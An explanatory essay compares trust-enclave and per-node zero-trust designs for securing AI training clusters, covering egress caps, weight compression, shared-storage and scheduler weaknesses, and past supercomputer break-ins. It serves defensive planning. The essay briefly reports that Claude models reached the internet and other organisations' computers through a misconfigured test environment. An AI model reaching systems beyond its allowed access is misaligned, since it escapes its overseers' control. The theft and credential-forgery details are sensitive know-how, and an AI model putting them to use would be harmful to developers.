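# Should an AI training cluster be one trusted enclave, or verify every node?

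## What is inside a training cluster, and what are the two designs?

An AI training cluster is a large group of servers, linked by fast networks, that train a single model together. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic, and one run can use hundreds or thousands of them for weeks. The run produces a set of numbers called the model's weights. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and tampering with the data or the weights during the run can change how the finished model behaves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's survey of the security standards in common use, names hostile states and sophisticated insiders as the attackers to plan for.

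Security engineers can protect a training cluster in two broad ways. In a trust enclave, they put strong checks around the cluster and let the machines inside interact freely. (The word "enclave" can also mean a protected area on a chip, but not here.) In per-node zero trust, they assume breach, which means planning as if an attacker already controls some machine inside. Each server must identify itself, pass a check of its software and get permission before it joins a job, reads data or contacts another server. Few authors defend either design in its pure form. The choice is harder for a training cluster than for an office network because its servers exchange so much data.

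### The parts of a cluster

The basic unit of a training cluster is the node, a server that typically has eight GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the Korean company Lablup, describes a cluster managed by Lablup's software. The cluster has 63 nodes, each with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Sixty nodes trained a language model with 102 billion parameters (individual weights), and the other three were spares. Each GPU has 192 GB of its own fast memory, which holds the weights during training.

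A cluster has two fabrics, the high-speed networks that join its GPUs. The scale-up fabric connects GPUs within a node or, in newer machines, across a rack. In Lablup's cluster it is NVIDIA's NVLink, which gives each GPU 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions. The scale-out fabric joins the nodes. Each of Lablup's nodes has eight InfiniBand ports of 400 gigabits a second, or 400 gigabytes a second in total. Storage and administrative traffic travel on two other, physically separate networks so that they don't interfere with traffic between GPUs. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a similar separation in the AI company Zyphra's cluster, where separate links run from the compute nodes to the storage and to the head node, the server that controls the others.

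Fast communication between nodes depends on remote direct memory access (RDMA). In an ordinary exchange, the receiving machine's operating system handles each message and can either refuse it or pass it to the right program. With RDMA, the network card writes directly into a region of memory that the program has opened for this purpose, without involving the receiving processor. This saves time but reduces the operating system's control. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn in *High-Performance Computing Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such traffic may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and lose its protections.

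Training data and checkpoints are kept on shared storage. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from which the run can restart after a fault. At the start of a run, each of Lablup's nodes loaded about 200 GB over some 25 minutes. Storage traffic then fell almost to zero, except when the nodes wrote a checkpoint, which they did about every two and a quarter hours for most of the run. Each node wrote about 20 GB, so a full checkpoint was about 1.2 TB, or nearly 12 bytes per parameter. That would fit 4 bytes for each weight plus the two 4-byte running averages that common training algorithms keep for every weight. A thief needs only the weights, and can store them at 2 bytes each or fewer. The Foundation for American Innovation describes checkpoints as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model, and recommends that operators treat the places that hold them as high-privilege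 systems.

The management plane boots, configures, schedules and monitors the nodes. Its scheduler decides which nodes each job gets, and it must assign all of a large training job's nodes at once because the job cannot start with some missing. The plane also includes the baseboard management controllers, small computers on each server's main board that let an administrator restart or reprogram the server even when its operating system is down. According to the Foundation's analysis, the management plane multiplies the blast radius, which is what an attacker can reach after compromising one component.

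The set of nodes in a job changes often. Lablup counted 224 multi-node training sessions in 73 days, about three a day, and operators repeatedly left out nodes that had failed or slowed down. A scheme that admits nodes one by one has to admit them daily, sometimes including a machine that has just come back from repair.

### Four zones

Guo and colleagues sort these parts into four zones in NIST SP 800-223. The high-performance computing zone holds the nodes and the fabrics. The data storage zone holds the shared file systems, including the checkpoints. The management zone holds the scheduler and the servers that configure everything else, and it connects to the nodes over an ordinary, slower network. The access zone holds the login servers, web portals and data-transfer machines, and it is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.

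Keeping the zones separate is harder than defining them. Guo and colleagues write that administrator privileges on storage cannot be effectively separated from those on the computers it serves. Most high-performance file systems rely on the operating system of each node that mounts them (attaches them as if they were a local disk) to check file permissions. A rogue machine that can mount such a file system therefore controls all the data on it.

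Their reference model also comes from a different kind of machine. Most high-performance computers serve many research groups with different rules about who may see what, and much of the guide concerns protecting users from each other. The Foundation for American Innovation looks instead at a cluster with one owner and one tenant, the usual arrangement for frontier training, where protecting users from each other matters less and the route by which weights could leave matters more. The zones still apply because they group machines by function. In *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*, a talk to supercomputer operators, Guo (2024) advised against "one size fits all" security and recommended controls that differ by zone as one way to add security without losing performance.

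### Why nearly all the traffic stays inside

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, every copy of the model in the cluster processes a different batch of data and computes gradients, which indicate how each weight should change to reduce the error. In synchronous training, the usual method, all the copies must average their gradients before any of them updates its weights, since otherwise their weights would drift apart. This averaging is called all-reduce. Lablup's cluster ran it across the nodes at every step, and a single slow node could stall the job.

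A large model does not fit on one GPU, so each copy spans several nodes (ten in Lablup's case, with six copies running side by side). Those nodes must also exchange intermediate results throughout each training step.

Our example cluster has 1,024 nodes with eight GPUs each, 8,192 GPUs in all, and trains a model of one trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2 TB. Each copy of the model is spread evenly over 32 nodes, so the cluster runs 32 copies. Each node holds 62.5 GB of weights, and each GPU holds just under 8 GB. This cluster size is realistic. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of Chinese language models, reports training on about 8,000 accelerators, eight to a node, in a computing centre equipped for trillion-scale models.

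Suppose that the gradients also take 2 bytes per parameter. In every step each node has to average its 62.5 GB of gradients with the 31 nodes that hold the same part of the model in the other copies. In the standard bandwidth-saving method, the nodes pass pieces around once to add them up and once more to distribute the totals, so each node sends

2 × (31/32) × 62.5 GB ≈ 121 GB.

Across 1,024 nodes, that is about 124 TB per step, or 62 times the size of the weights, not counting the exchanges within each copy. At 400 GB a second per node, as with Lablup's nodes, the averaging alone would take at least 0.3 seconds.

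Much less data has to cross the cluster's boundary. Training data, software and engineers' commands go in, and logs and eventually a finished model come out. The finished model is 2 TB, less than 2 per cent of the internal traffic of one step, and a run repeats the step for weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation describes this as a move from north-south traffic (in and out of the data centre) to east-west traffic (inside it), and concludes that the move makes traditional segmentation and inline inspection less useful. An inspection device at the edge has a modest flow to examine, but one between the nodes would have to keep up with 124 TB per step.

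Traffic volume does not determine which nodes need to communicate, though. In the example, each node regularly communicates with 62 others: the 31 that share its copy of the model and the 31 that hold the same part of the model in other copies. Apart from some cluster-wide coordination, it has little need to contact the remaining 961, although it can reach them all on an open fabric.

### What NIST means by zero trust

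John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" while at the research firm Forrester. The usual reference for it is NIST's SP 800-207. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), as that publication is titled, defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate access decisions, request by request and with the least privilege necessary, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A later NIST practice guide builds on the concepts in SP 800-207.

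In Rose and colleagues' model, a person, program or device asks for access to a resource. A policy decision point decides whether to grant the request, and a policy enforcement point in the path of the traffic allows or blocks it accordingly. Everything behind the enforcement point is the implicit trust zone, where no further checks take place. They compare this zone to the gate area of an airport, where everyone is trusted after passing through security once. Because an enforcement point cannot apply rules to anything beyond it, they conclude that the implicit trust zone must be as small as possible.

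They list seven tenets, in substance:

1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it takes place.
3. It grants access to each resource separately and per session.
4. Access depends on a policy that takes account of the current state of the requester and its device.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of every device it owns or works with.
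6. It enforces authentication (who is asking) and authorisation (what they may do) before access, and re-evaluates both.
7. It collects what it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses this to improve its policies.

The second tenet bears most directly on a cluster. Rose and colleagues add that "network location alone does not imply trust", and they assume that an organisation should not treat its whole private network as an implicit trust zone. Devices should act as if an attacker were present, which for Rose and colleagues means authenticating all connections and encrypting all traffic. The third tenet is less strict. It allows the check on a requester to have happened only "sometime recently", and they do not fix how long a session lasts, leaving the architect to decide whether a training run of several weeks is one session or millions.

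Rose and colleagues also call the tenets an ideal goal that a given organisation may not fully reach, and describe several ways to deploy them. The strictest puts an enforcement component on or directly in front of each resource. The enclave-based model puts one gateway at the boundary of a group of resources, such as an on-site data centre. They suggest it for resources that serve a single business function, and for older applications or data centres that cannot have individual gateways. They say the gateway "may not be able to protect each resource individually", and that people may see resources they have no privilege to use. In the example cluster, a gateway that correctly admits an engineer's job does not control which of the 1,024 nodes that job then contacts.

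### The two designs, stated precisely

In a trust enclave, nodes accept traffic from each other because they are inside the same boundary. The operator concentrates effort on that boundary, checking people, software and data as they cross it. The operator keeps entrances few, checks identity strictly, controls the building, and perhaps sets an egress cap (a hard limit on the rate at which data can leave). Inside, nodes do not authenticate each other, the fabric carries data unencrypted, and a node needs only the scheduler's assignment to join a job.

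Under per-node zero trust, a node gets no access just for being inside the cluster. Each node has its own cryptographic identity. Before it joins a job, it supplies an attestation, which is a signed proof, rooted in hardware, of the firmware and software it is running. The operator then authorises it for a particular job and for particular files and peers. Microsegmentation enforces the limits on peers, using network rules that let each machine or job reach only the peers it needs. The enforcement point sits at the node, preferably somewhere that an intruder on the node cannot alter, such as a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. If a later check fails, the operator can withdraw the permission. This design does not require a decision about every packet. An operator could check each node once at the start of a job and leave the fast traffic alone, or could also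 authenticate and encrypt every connection.

The two designs are therefore ends of a range, and a cluster's place on it depends on where the last check sits.

| Last check at the | What passes without a further check in the example cluster | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Traffic among all 1,024 nodes, the storage and the management servers | One gateway at the edge |
| Zone | Traffic among the 1,024 nodes | Separate networks and gateways for storage and management |
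| Job | Traffic among the nodes of one job | Network partitions that follow the scheduler's assignments |
| Node | Traffic inside a node, and with its permitted peers (about 62) once it has joined | Attestation, microsegmentation |
| Connection | Traffic inside a node only | Authentication and encryption between each pair of nodes |

For a frontier developer, isolating each job can add little to isolating the whole zone. If one run fills the cluster, the job contains all 1,024 nodes, and its boundary encloses as much of the fabric as the zone's does. Isolating jobs helps when several teams or experiments share the machines. To divide a single large run, the operator has to put boundaries around individual nodes.

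### Why both can claim the name

An operator who builds a trusted enclave can cite the gateway model, which Rose and colleagues list as a way to deploy a zero trust architecture. A cluster that only trains one model also fits their description of resources with a single business function, and they expect most organisations to mix zero trust with perimeter defences for an indefinite period. An operator who verifies every node can cite their tenets of zero trust and their call for the smallest possible implicit trust zone.

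On the text alone, the second claim is stronger. Rose and colleagues offer the gateway model largely for systems that cannot have anything better, and an enclave of 1,024 nodes is a large implicit trust zone. But their document was written for office networks, remote workers and cloud services, and it does not address whether the hardware and speed of a GPU fabric allow anything better. The Foundation for American Innovation holds that inspection and enforcement points "simply don't exist in accelerator fabrics". If so, the gateway model is appropriate for the fabric, but not necessarily for the storage or the management plane, which run at lower speeds and often on their own networks.

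*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes the access system of Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer with 5,448 GPUs, as a zero trust architecture. Users and administrators receive short-lived credentials tied to their roles, no administrator has power over all services, and the access, management and computing zones sit on segmented networks. *Isambard-AI* (2024), a companion paper on the machine, adds that requests to the management services go through a gateway with mutual TLS, a protocol in which both ends present certificates. It also explains that host-based controls and tightly firewalled network segments are not preferred in such a data centre, because some of them reduce performance or hinder technical innovation.

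Alam and colleagues acknowledge that supercomputers typically rely on a trusted domain where the hardware can run at close to full speed, and that encryption is not yet common in high-performance networks and parallel file systems. System-level encryption on Isambard was still in progress when they wrote. Its management plane was therefore near the bottom row of the table, while its fabric was near the top. The builders could still apply NIST's term to the whole system.

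## Why trust everything inside one hardened boundary?

Operators usually leave a fabric open for speed, but there is also a security argument for doing so. A large training job has one owner, and its nodes work with the same secrets, so there are few access decisions to make between them. Checks add the least overhead at the edge of the cluster, where traffic is lightest. If the enclave runs only a small set of approved programs, an intruder has few ways in. An operator can also test one boundary more thoroughly than thousands. Much of the argument rests on the egress cap, because model weights are so large that a low enough limit on outbound bandwidth makes them very hard to steal. These claims come from different authors, most of whom also want some checks inside the boundary.

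### One owner and one set of secrets

Machines on an office network have different jobs and permissions, so a gateway that keeps a visitor's laptop away from the payroll server is useful. In the example cluster, a single scheduler has put all 1,024 nodes on the same job for the same company. If every node needs the others, a policy decision point between them would approve every legitimate request. If it checked only the node's identity, it would also approve an intruder's requests, because an intruder who controls a node can use its identity. A check between nodes is useful only if it can detect a compromised node, or if some requests should be refused even when they come from a healthy one.

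Each node needs only its own thirty-second of the weights, so a rule could refuse its requests for the other 31 pieces. That rule alone would achieve little if the node can also mount the storage that holds the checkpoints, because an intruder on the node could read the whole model there.

Clusters also often run more than one job. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that specifies an enclave with an egress cap, lists several kinds of work that need direct access to the weights, including training, running the finished model, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and studying the model's inner workings. Different teams may do each of these, and a mistake by one team could expose the others. A defender of the enclave can reply that each job should have its own enclave, but each split moves the last check from the zone towards the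 job and makes it harder to lend idle GPUs between jobs. The claim that there is nothing to decide is therefore strongest for a single run that fills the whole cluster.

### Checking where traffic is thin

An inspection device at the edge of the example cluster has far less traffic to examine than one between the nodes. If the operator limits outbound traffic to 1 gigabit a second, the device can examine all of it, and a person could approve unusual transfers one at a time.

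Incoming traffic is harder to judge, however little of it there is. Training data arrives in bulk from outside, and an attacker may have planted text in it that changes how the model behaves. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a staging area until it passes automatic screening and human review, but they say the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. Checking each node would not solve this problem either, because a node that passes every check will still train on poisoned text. The problem makes the enclave's boundary less dependable but does not favor per-node zero trust.

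### A small set of signed programs

An intruder might exploit any program on a node. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, argued that complex systems give attackers more openings, and that stopping the most capable states would require radically simpler ones. An enclave's nodes are easier to simplify because they have a narrow purpose. The operator can install only the programs the job needs, test and cryptographically sign each one, and set the nodes to refuse anything unsigned.

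A signature proves who approved a program, but not that the program is safe. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) lists attacks through software libraries and development tools among the main threats to the weights of the company's Claude models. A compromised library can pass review and receive a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data, and that current AI chips lack a mechanism to prevent this.

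Researchers also change training code often, and each change needs review before it can run. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code and uses Claude to help with the routine ones. By its own account, this has not slowed its engineers significantly, but that account concerns code repositories, which are easier to control than everything that runs on a training cluster. Thiergart left open what a radically simpler set of training software would look like.

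Another drawback of uniform software is that if all 1,024 nodes run the same programs, an intruder who can exploit a flaw on one node can probably exploit it on the others. Attestation would not remove this weakness, because every node would correctly report that it was running the approved but flawed program.

### One boundary to test

With one gateway and a few other links, a test team can try to get something out through every route and repeat the tests after each change. Rules for each node would give the team far more to check. In the example cluster, 62 permitted peers per node make nearly 32,000 permitted pairs, and the list changes whenever the scheduler replaces a node. But software can generate these rules from the scheduler's assignments, so the team could focus on testing the generator and a sample of its output.

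One mistake may be enough to open a single boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet, and then other organisations' computers, through a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment. That environment was not a training cluster, and an operator can misconfigure rules on nodes too. But a mistake in one node's rules usually exposes less than a mistake at the only gateway.

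The weights may also sit behind more than one boundary. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of protective measures for AI developers, a limit on outgoing data works only if it covers every output connection of every place that stores the weights. Thiergart noted in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. Finished models spread to more places. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through its own service and three other companies' cloud platforms, which suggests that copies of the weights sit behind several boundaries. Keeping every copy behind one boundary is easier during a training run.

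### How an egress cap works

An egress cap, which limits how much data can leave a data centre, restricts theft even if nobody recognises the attack. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over its network, however they broke in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that language models write, bases its case for caps on this. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed such limits in 2024, arguing that a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces.

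The operator can build the cap into the hardware, for example by installing only fixed, low-speed connections. An intruder who controls every server inside still cannot send data faster than those connections allow. The cap does not stop people from carrying data out, and 2 TB fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the operator also has to control the building.

The time needed to steal the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The example model takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, so stealing it at 1 gigabit a second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. It takes 18.5 days over a link 100 times slower, and 185 days over one 1,000 times slower.

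These figures assume that the thief sends the weights uncompressed, at 16 bits each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, who found that a thief could probably compress a model to about 1 bit per weight, and perhaps further. This much compression damages the model, but in their scenario the thief repairs the damage with further training after the theft. At 1 bit per weight, the example model would shrink to 125 GB, and each transfer time would fall by a factor of 16.

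| Cap | Time for 2 TB | Time for 125 GB | Data allowed out per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 10.8 TB |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 28 hours | 108 GB |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 11.6 days | 10.8 GB |

A cap by itself only delays the thief, so the operator has to notice the theft before it finishes. If the operator is confident of finding an intruder within 90 days, the cap has to be about 2 megabits a second to protect the full 2 TB. To protect the compressed copy, it has to be about 130 kilobits a second, which is slow even for a home connection. A patient thief can also use only part of the allowance so that the traffic looks normal. This lowers the risk of detection on any given day but gives the operator more days to find the thief.

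Compression therefore weakens an upload limit but doesn't make it useless. Even *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which argues that attackers can compress weights to make them easier to steal, calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. It also recommends limiting transfers between components inside a system, to slow a thief before they reach the exit. An operator who adopts those internal limits no longer trusts everything inside the boundary equally.

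### What still has to cross

The cap relies on the weights being much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a developer needs other controls where it fails. The cap limits only outgoing data, so code and training data coming in are not a problem, but logs, checkpoints and results need attention.

An outbound limit of 1 megabit a second, shared among 1,024 nodes, leaves each node about 120 bytes a second for logs, or roughly one line of text. Detailed measurements from every GPU would quickly exceed that, so engineers would have to store them inside the enclave and send out only summaries, or debug from terminals inside it.

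Checkpoints are much too large to copy out routinely over a link slow enough to protect the weights. At Lablup's ratio of bytes to parameters, each of the example model's checkpoints would be about 12 TB. Copying them out as often as Lablup's cluster wrote them would take a link of about 12 gigabits a second, and a thief could send the 2 TB of weights through that link in under 23 minutes. Routine checkpoints therefore have to stay inside. A developer who wants a backup elsewhere, in case of fire for example, has to send it on encrypted drives or accept a very slow copy.

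The finished model is the hardest result to release, because the cap exists to hold it back. The operator can carry it out on encrypted drives under guard, or run it inside the enclave and let only its answers leave. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, partly supports the second arrangement by recommending that applications reach a model only through a narrow, hardened interface.

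Text answers are small and compress well. Weights are harder to compress, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues for tighter caps on outgoing data. It proposes that the most capable models send only very short replies to a weaker model outside the boundary, which would then write out the full answer. The paper acknowledges that strict caps could still inconvenience legitimate users. Images and video take up much more room than text, so a model that produces them needs a higher cap. A cluster that only trains has nobody outside waiting for answers, so its outgoing traffic is much easier to keep small.

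### Anthropic's use of egress limits

Anthropic announced egress controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier of protections from the company's own safety policy. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. They were among more than 100 new security controls, and Anthropic described them as more experimental than the others, many of which follow established practice elsewhere.

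At that stage the company called the controls "preliminary". It expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, even after compromising its systems in other ways. To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, and this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Any developer that adopts a cap will probably have to do the same, since a cap can't limit data leaving by routes the developer doesn't know about.

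The controls were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them first among ten notable protections for its weights. It claimed that they make stealing several terabytes of weights "more time-consuming and detectable", which is more modest than its original goal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as using egress limits to obtain strong guarantees against theft, but Anthropic's own descriptions do not support that. They give no figure for the limit, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

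Anthropic also does not rely on the boundary alone. The same list of ten includes separating networks by sensitivity, so that an intruder in a less sensitive system cannot easily reach a more sensitive one, and requiring a second employee to approve access to weights. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or insiders with standing access to the weights. Those excluded groups are close to the attackers that the Foundation for American Innovation would plan for. Anthropic's experience shows that a large developer can operate some form of egress limit while serving customers, but not yet that the limit can stop the strongest attackers.

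Anthropic regards the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. In early 2026 it planned a small mock-up of how its main work would run under extreme security. Its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of earlier security targets, describes this setup as isolated networks with a few restricted remote connections. In May 2026 the company reported that, after its first discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

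By 19 October Anthropic had built prototypes. It spent most of its effort running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and had not concentrated on the matching physical security. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) said it planned to run inference, the use of finished models, in isolated environments in the near future. It also committed to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as its existing ones. The roadmap did not include a similar plan for training, so the company had moved closer to an isolated enclave for finished models than for the clusters that train them.

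### Secrets too small for a cap

A bandwidth cap protects data in proportion to its size, and some of a developer's most valuable secrets are tiny. Thiergart notes that an algorithmic secret, such as a better training method, may be only a few lines of code, and considers such secrets much harder to protect than weights. At 1 megabit a second, a megabyte of source code takes eight seconds to send out, and a 256-bit encryption key takes less than a millisecond.

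Losing an encryption key can also defeat the cap on outbound network traffic. Suppose the cap is too tight for backups, so the operator sends them out on encrypted drives. A thief who steals a drive and smuggles out its key has the whole model, though only 32 bytes crossed the network. The operator can keep the keys in hardware that the servers cannot read. Because this protects against an intruder who already controls a server, it belongs more to per-node zero trust than to the enclave.

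Defenders of the enclave can also restrict the form of outgoing data, not just the amount. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends fixed formats for outgoing data and a rule that servers send messages only in reply to incoming requests. The rule prevents a compromised server from sending data out unprompted. An accomplice outside could still send an innocent-looking request and receive a secret hidden in the reply, so the paper combines the rule with checks on who is making requests. These measures make small thefts harder, but none gives a guarantee like the one a cap gives for 2 TB.

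An attacker can also learn about a model from its ordinary answers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites work by Carlini and colleagues, in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design by querying it over time. An attacker might also train a new model to imitate the answers. These are mainly risks for a model in use, and a cluster that only trains has little exposure to them. A cap on outgoing data also does nothing against sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out.

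### Training across several sites

An egress cap limits traffic on the same link that a training run spread over several sites needs for large transfers. Suppose the example cluster's 32 copies of the model are split equally between two sites. After each step, each site adds up the gradients from its 16 copies and sends the total to the other site. That total is 2 TB, the same size as the model.

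At 1 gigabit a second, the exchange would take 4.4 hours per step. To finish it in ten seconds, the link would have to carry 1.6 terabits a second, and an intruder who could redirect that link could send out the weights in ten seconds. Developers can compress gradients, which reduces the bandwidth they need, but thieves can compress weights too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the same trade-off for a different purpose, preventing developers from secretly joining small groups of chips into a larger training system. It suggests that slowing each gradient exchange to ten hours might be enough to discourage this. In the example, that would mean a cap of about 440 megabits a second, which is still far too high to guard against theft.

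A developer could treat both sites as one enclave and encrypt the link between them, so that data crossing it doesn't count as leaving. The boundary then includes a long cable that the developer cannot watch along its whole length, and an intruder at either site can reach the other. Thiergart and colleagues reject this design for defending against the strongest states. They would confine each enclave that holds weights to one facility and move any data above the egress cap between facilities on encrypted drives. They concede that this may rule out training across sites, but mention a speculative workaround in which the sites exchange gradients by drive once a day. Against weaker attackers, an encrypted link may be good enough, and a developer could apply the egress cap only to connections that lead outside the enclave.

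## What can an intruder do after taking one node?

An intruder who gets into a trusted enclave meets few further checks, so the damage depends on what the compromised node can reach. In the example cluster, each node holds 62.5 GB of weights, a thirty-second of the model. If the node can also mount the checkpoint storage, the intruder can copy all 2 TB. The intruder may also reach other machines through the scheduler, the fabric or the management plane, which is called lateral movement. Restricting which nodes can contact each other does little to protect the weights, because the peers a node needs hold the rest of the model. Restricting what each node can read from storage is much more effective.

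### The case for assuming a breach

*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), argues that firewalls and virtual private networks often fail against insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. These attacks use routes the operator has to leave open. A thief with an engineer's password can get through a firewall that admits the engineer, and code hidden in a library gets in when the operator installs the library.

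If an attacker will eventually get in, the operator has to consider what they will find. The expected loss from a break-in is its probability times the damage. A stronger boundary lowers the probability, and checks inside it lower the damage. If one compromised machine exposes the whole model, the operator has to stop every break-in for as long as the weights are valuable.

A large cluster gives attackers many chances. Suppose that in any month an attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of compromising each of the 1,024 nodes. Over a three-month run, the chance of losing at least one node is

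1 − 0.9999^3072 ≈ 26 per cent.

The rate is invented, and the calculation treats the nodes as independent even though they are identical machines. One flaw may let an attacker take hundreds of them together, so real break-ins would probably be rarer and much larger than the calculation suggests.

Operators also have less time to close known flaws. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first known use by attackers has fallen sharply since 2018. They note that one failed node can halt a run of several weeks, which gives operators a reason to delay any repair that requires restarting machines.

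An attacker who compromises a storage server that holds readable checkpoints already has the model, even under zero trust. Guo and Tomlinson's conclusion that zero trust prevents model theft even after one component is compromised is therefore too strong.

### The 2020 break-ins at supercomputing centres

In May 2020 attackers broke into supercomputers across Europe. SiliconANGLE's *Supercomputers in Europe hacked to run cryptocurrency mining software* (2020) reported at least a dozen targets in Germany, the UK, Switzerland and Spain. The attackers logged in with stolen credentials for SSH, the standard tool for controlling a computer remotely. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, analysed two of the incidents. It found an attacker "hopping from one victim to another" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine) and victims as far away as China and North America.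 It could not confirm how the attackers had stolen the credentials or whether the two incidents were connected, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020). EGI (2020) said it had no evidence of attacks on its members' centres.

A stolen login gives an attacker only one user's permissions. According to HEXUS, the security company Cado thought the attackers who broke into supercomputers across Europe had then used a published software flaw to gain root, the administrator account with full control of a machine. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* reported that they installed programs that mined the cryptocurrency Monero, in one case only at night to avoid notice. Duo identified what looked like a separate set of attacks that installed a backdoor but no mining software.

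The clean-up extended beyond the known damage. The University of Edinburgh took its ARCHER supercomputer offline and had to replace every password and SSH key. The Flemish supercomputer centre (VSC) had found nothing abnormal on its machines, but its *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) announced that it would revoke every key users had uploaded before that date.

These machines served researchers from many universities, whereas far fewer people can log in to a frontier training cluster. The attackers also mostly wanted processing time, so the episode is weak evidence about how often someone would break into a training cluster or steal a model. But it shows that an intruder with valid credentials can get through several well-run boundaries one after another.

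### What one node holds

An intruder with root on one node of the example cluster gets the weights on its GPUs, which are of little use without the other 31 pieces. The intruder also gets the training data the node is processing and the node's credentials for the storage and the scheduler.

The intruder can also read the data that the node's 62 regular peers send it during training, which is gradients for the node's own piece of the model and intermediate results. Encrypting these connections would not prevent this, because the node has to decrypt the data to use it. This traffic does not normally include other nodes' weights.

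Every node runs the same training program, so an intruder who takes one node can copy all of it. If the developer's secret is a better training method in that program, the intruder can steal it from the first node, and no rule about the other 1,023 nodes can prevent that.

The intruder can also damage the model without stealing anything. A node that passes on false totals during gradient averaging can alter its 1/32 share of the model in all 32 copies. Large errors would probably show up as a sudden drop in the model's performance, but small ones might not. Restricting which peers a node may contact would not prevent this, because the node sends the false totals to peers it is supposed to contact.

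### Shared storage

The nodes enforce permissions on the shared files, so an intruder with root on one node can ignore them. Guo and colleagues add that a rogue machine with such a file system mounted can forge traffic on the fast network and may gain privileges in other zones. They advise operators not to mount a file system outside its security boundary. This keeps out unauthorized machines but doesn't stop the intruder in the example, who controls a machine that is allowed inside the boundary.

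Encryption helps only if the operator divides the keys. Guo and colleagues explain that encrypting a whole file system does not separate one user from another, while encrypting with a key for each user or group stops even an administrator from reading a user's files. On a cluster with a single training run, all the nodes work for the same user, so one key per user would let every node read the whole model. To limit a node to its own part, the operator needs a separate key or permission for each of the 32 pieces.

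Limiting each node to the pieces of the checkpoint it needs is practical because those pieces are a small share of the whole. A node restarting from the example model's 12 TB checkpoint needs a thirty-second of it, or 375 GB. An intruder who copies all the weights, which take up 4 TB at the checkpoint's precision, reads more than ten times that. The storage servers have to enforce the limit, because an intruder with root can switch off any rule that runs on the node.

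Restarts can weaken such a limit, because a node may get a different piece of the model each time. Lablup's cluster started about three multi-node sessions a day. At that rate, if pieces were assigned at random, an intruder who stayed on one node would see all 32 after about 130 restarts on average, or roughly six weeks. Pieces from different weeks of training would not fit together exactly, which reduces their value. The operator can avoid the problem by giving each node the same piece after every restart.

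Nodes must also write to the checkpoint store, so an intruder may be able to change the saved model. Guo and colleagues suggest recording a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A hash reveals later tampering, but not whether a compromised node wrote false weights in the first place.

### The scheduler's authority

A scheduler runs with high privileges because it starts programs on behalf of the people who submit jobs. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, root access on one compute node may be equivalent to root access on every system in the cluster's zones. The machines delegate authority to each other, so when one reports that a request comes from a particular user, the others may act on it without asking that user for proof.

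Slurm, a scheduler that many AI clusters use, often authenticates requests with a service called MUNGE. MUNGE uses a secret key to create a credential for each request, and the receiving machine checks the credential with the same key. Slurm's documentation, in SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins*, requires all hosts in the cluster to share that key, so any machine that can check a credential can also forge one. An intruder with root on one of the example's 1,024 nodes can read the key there and pose as any user.

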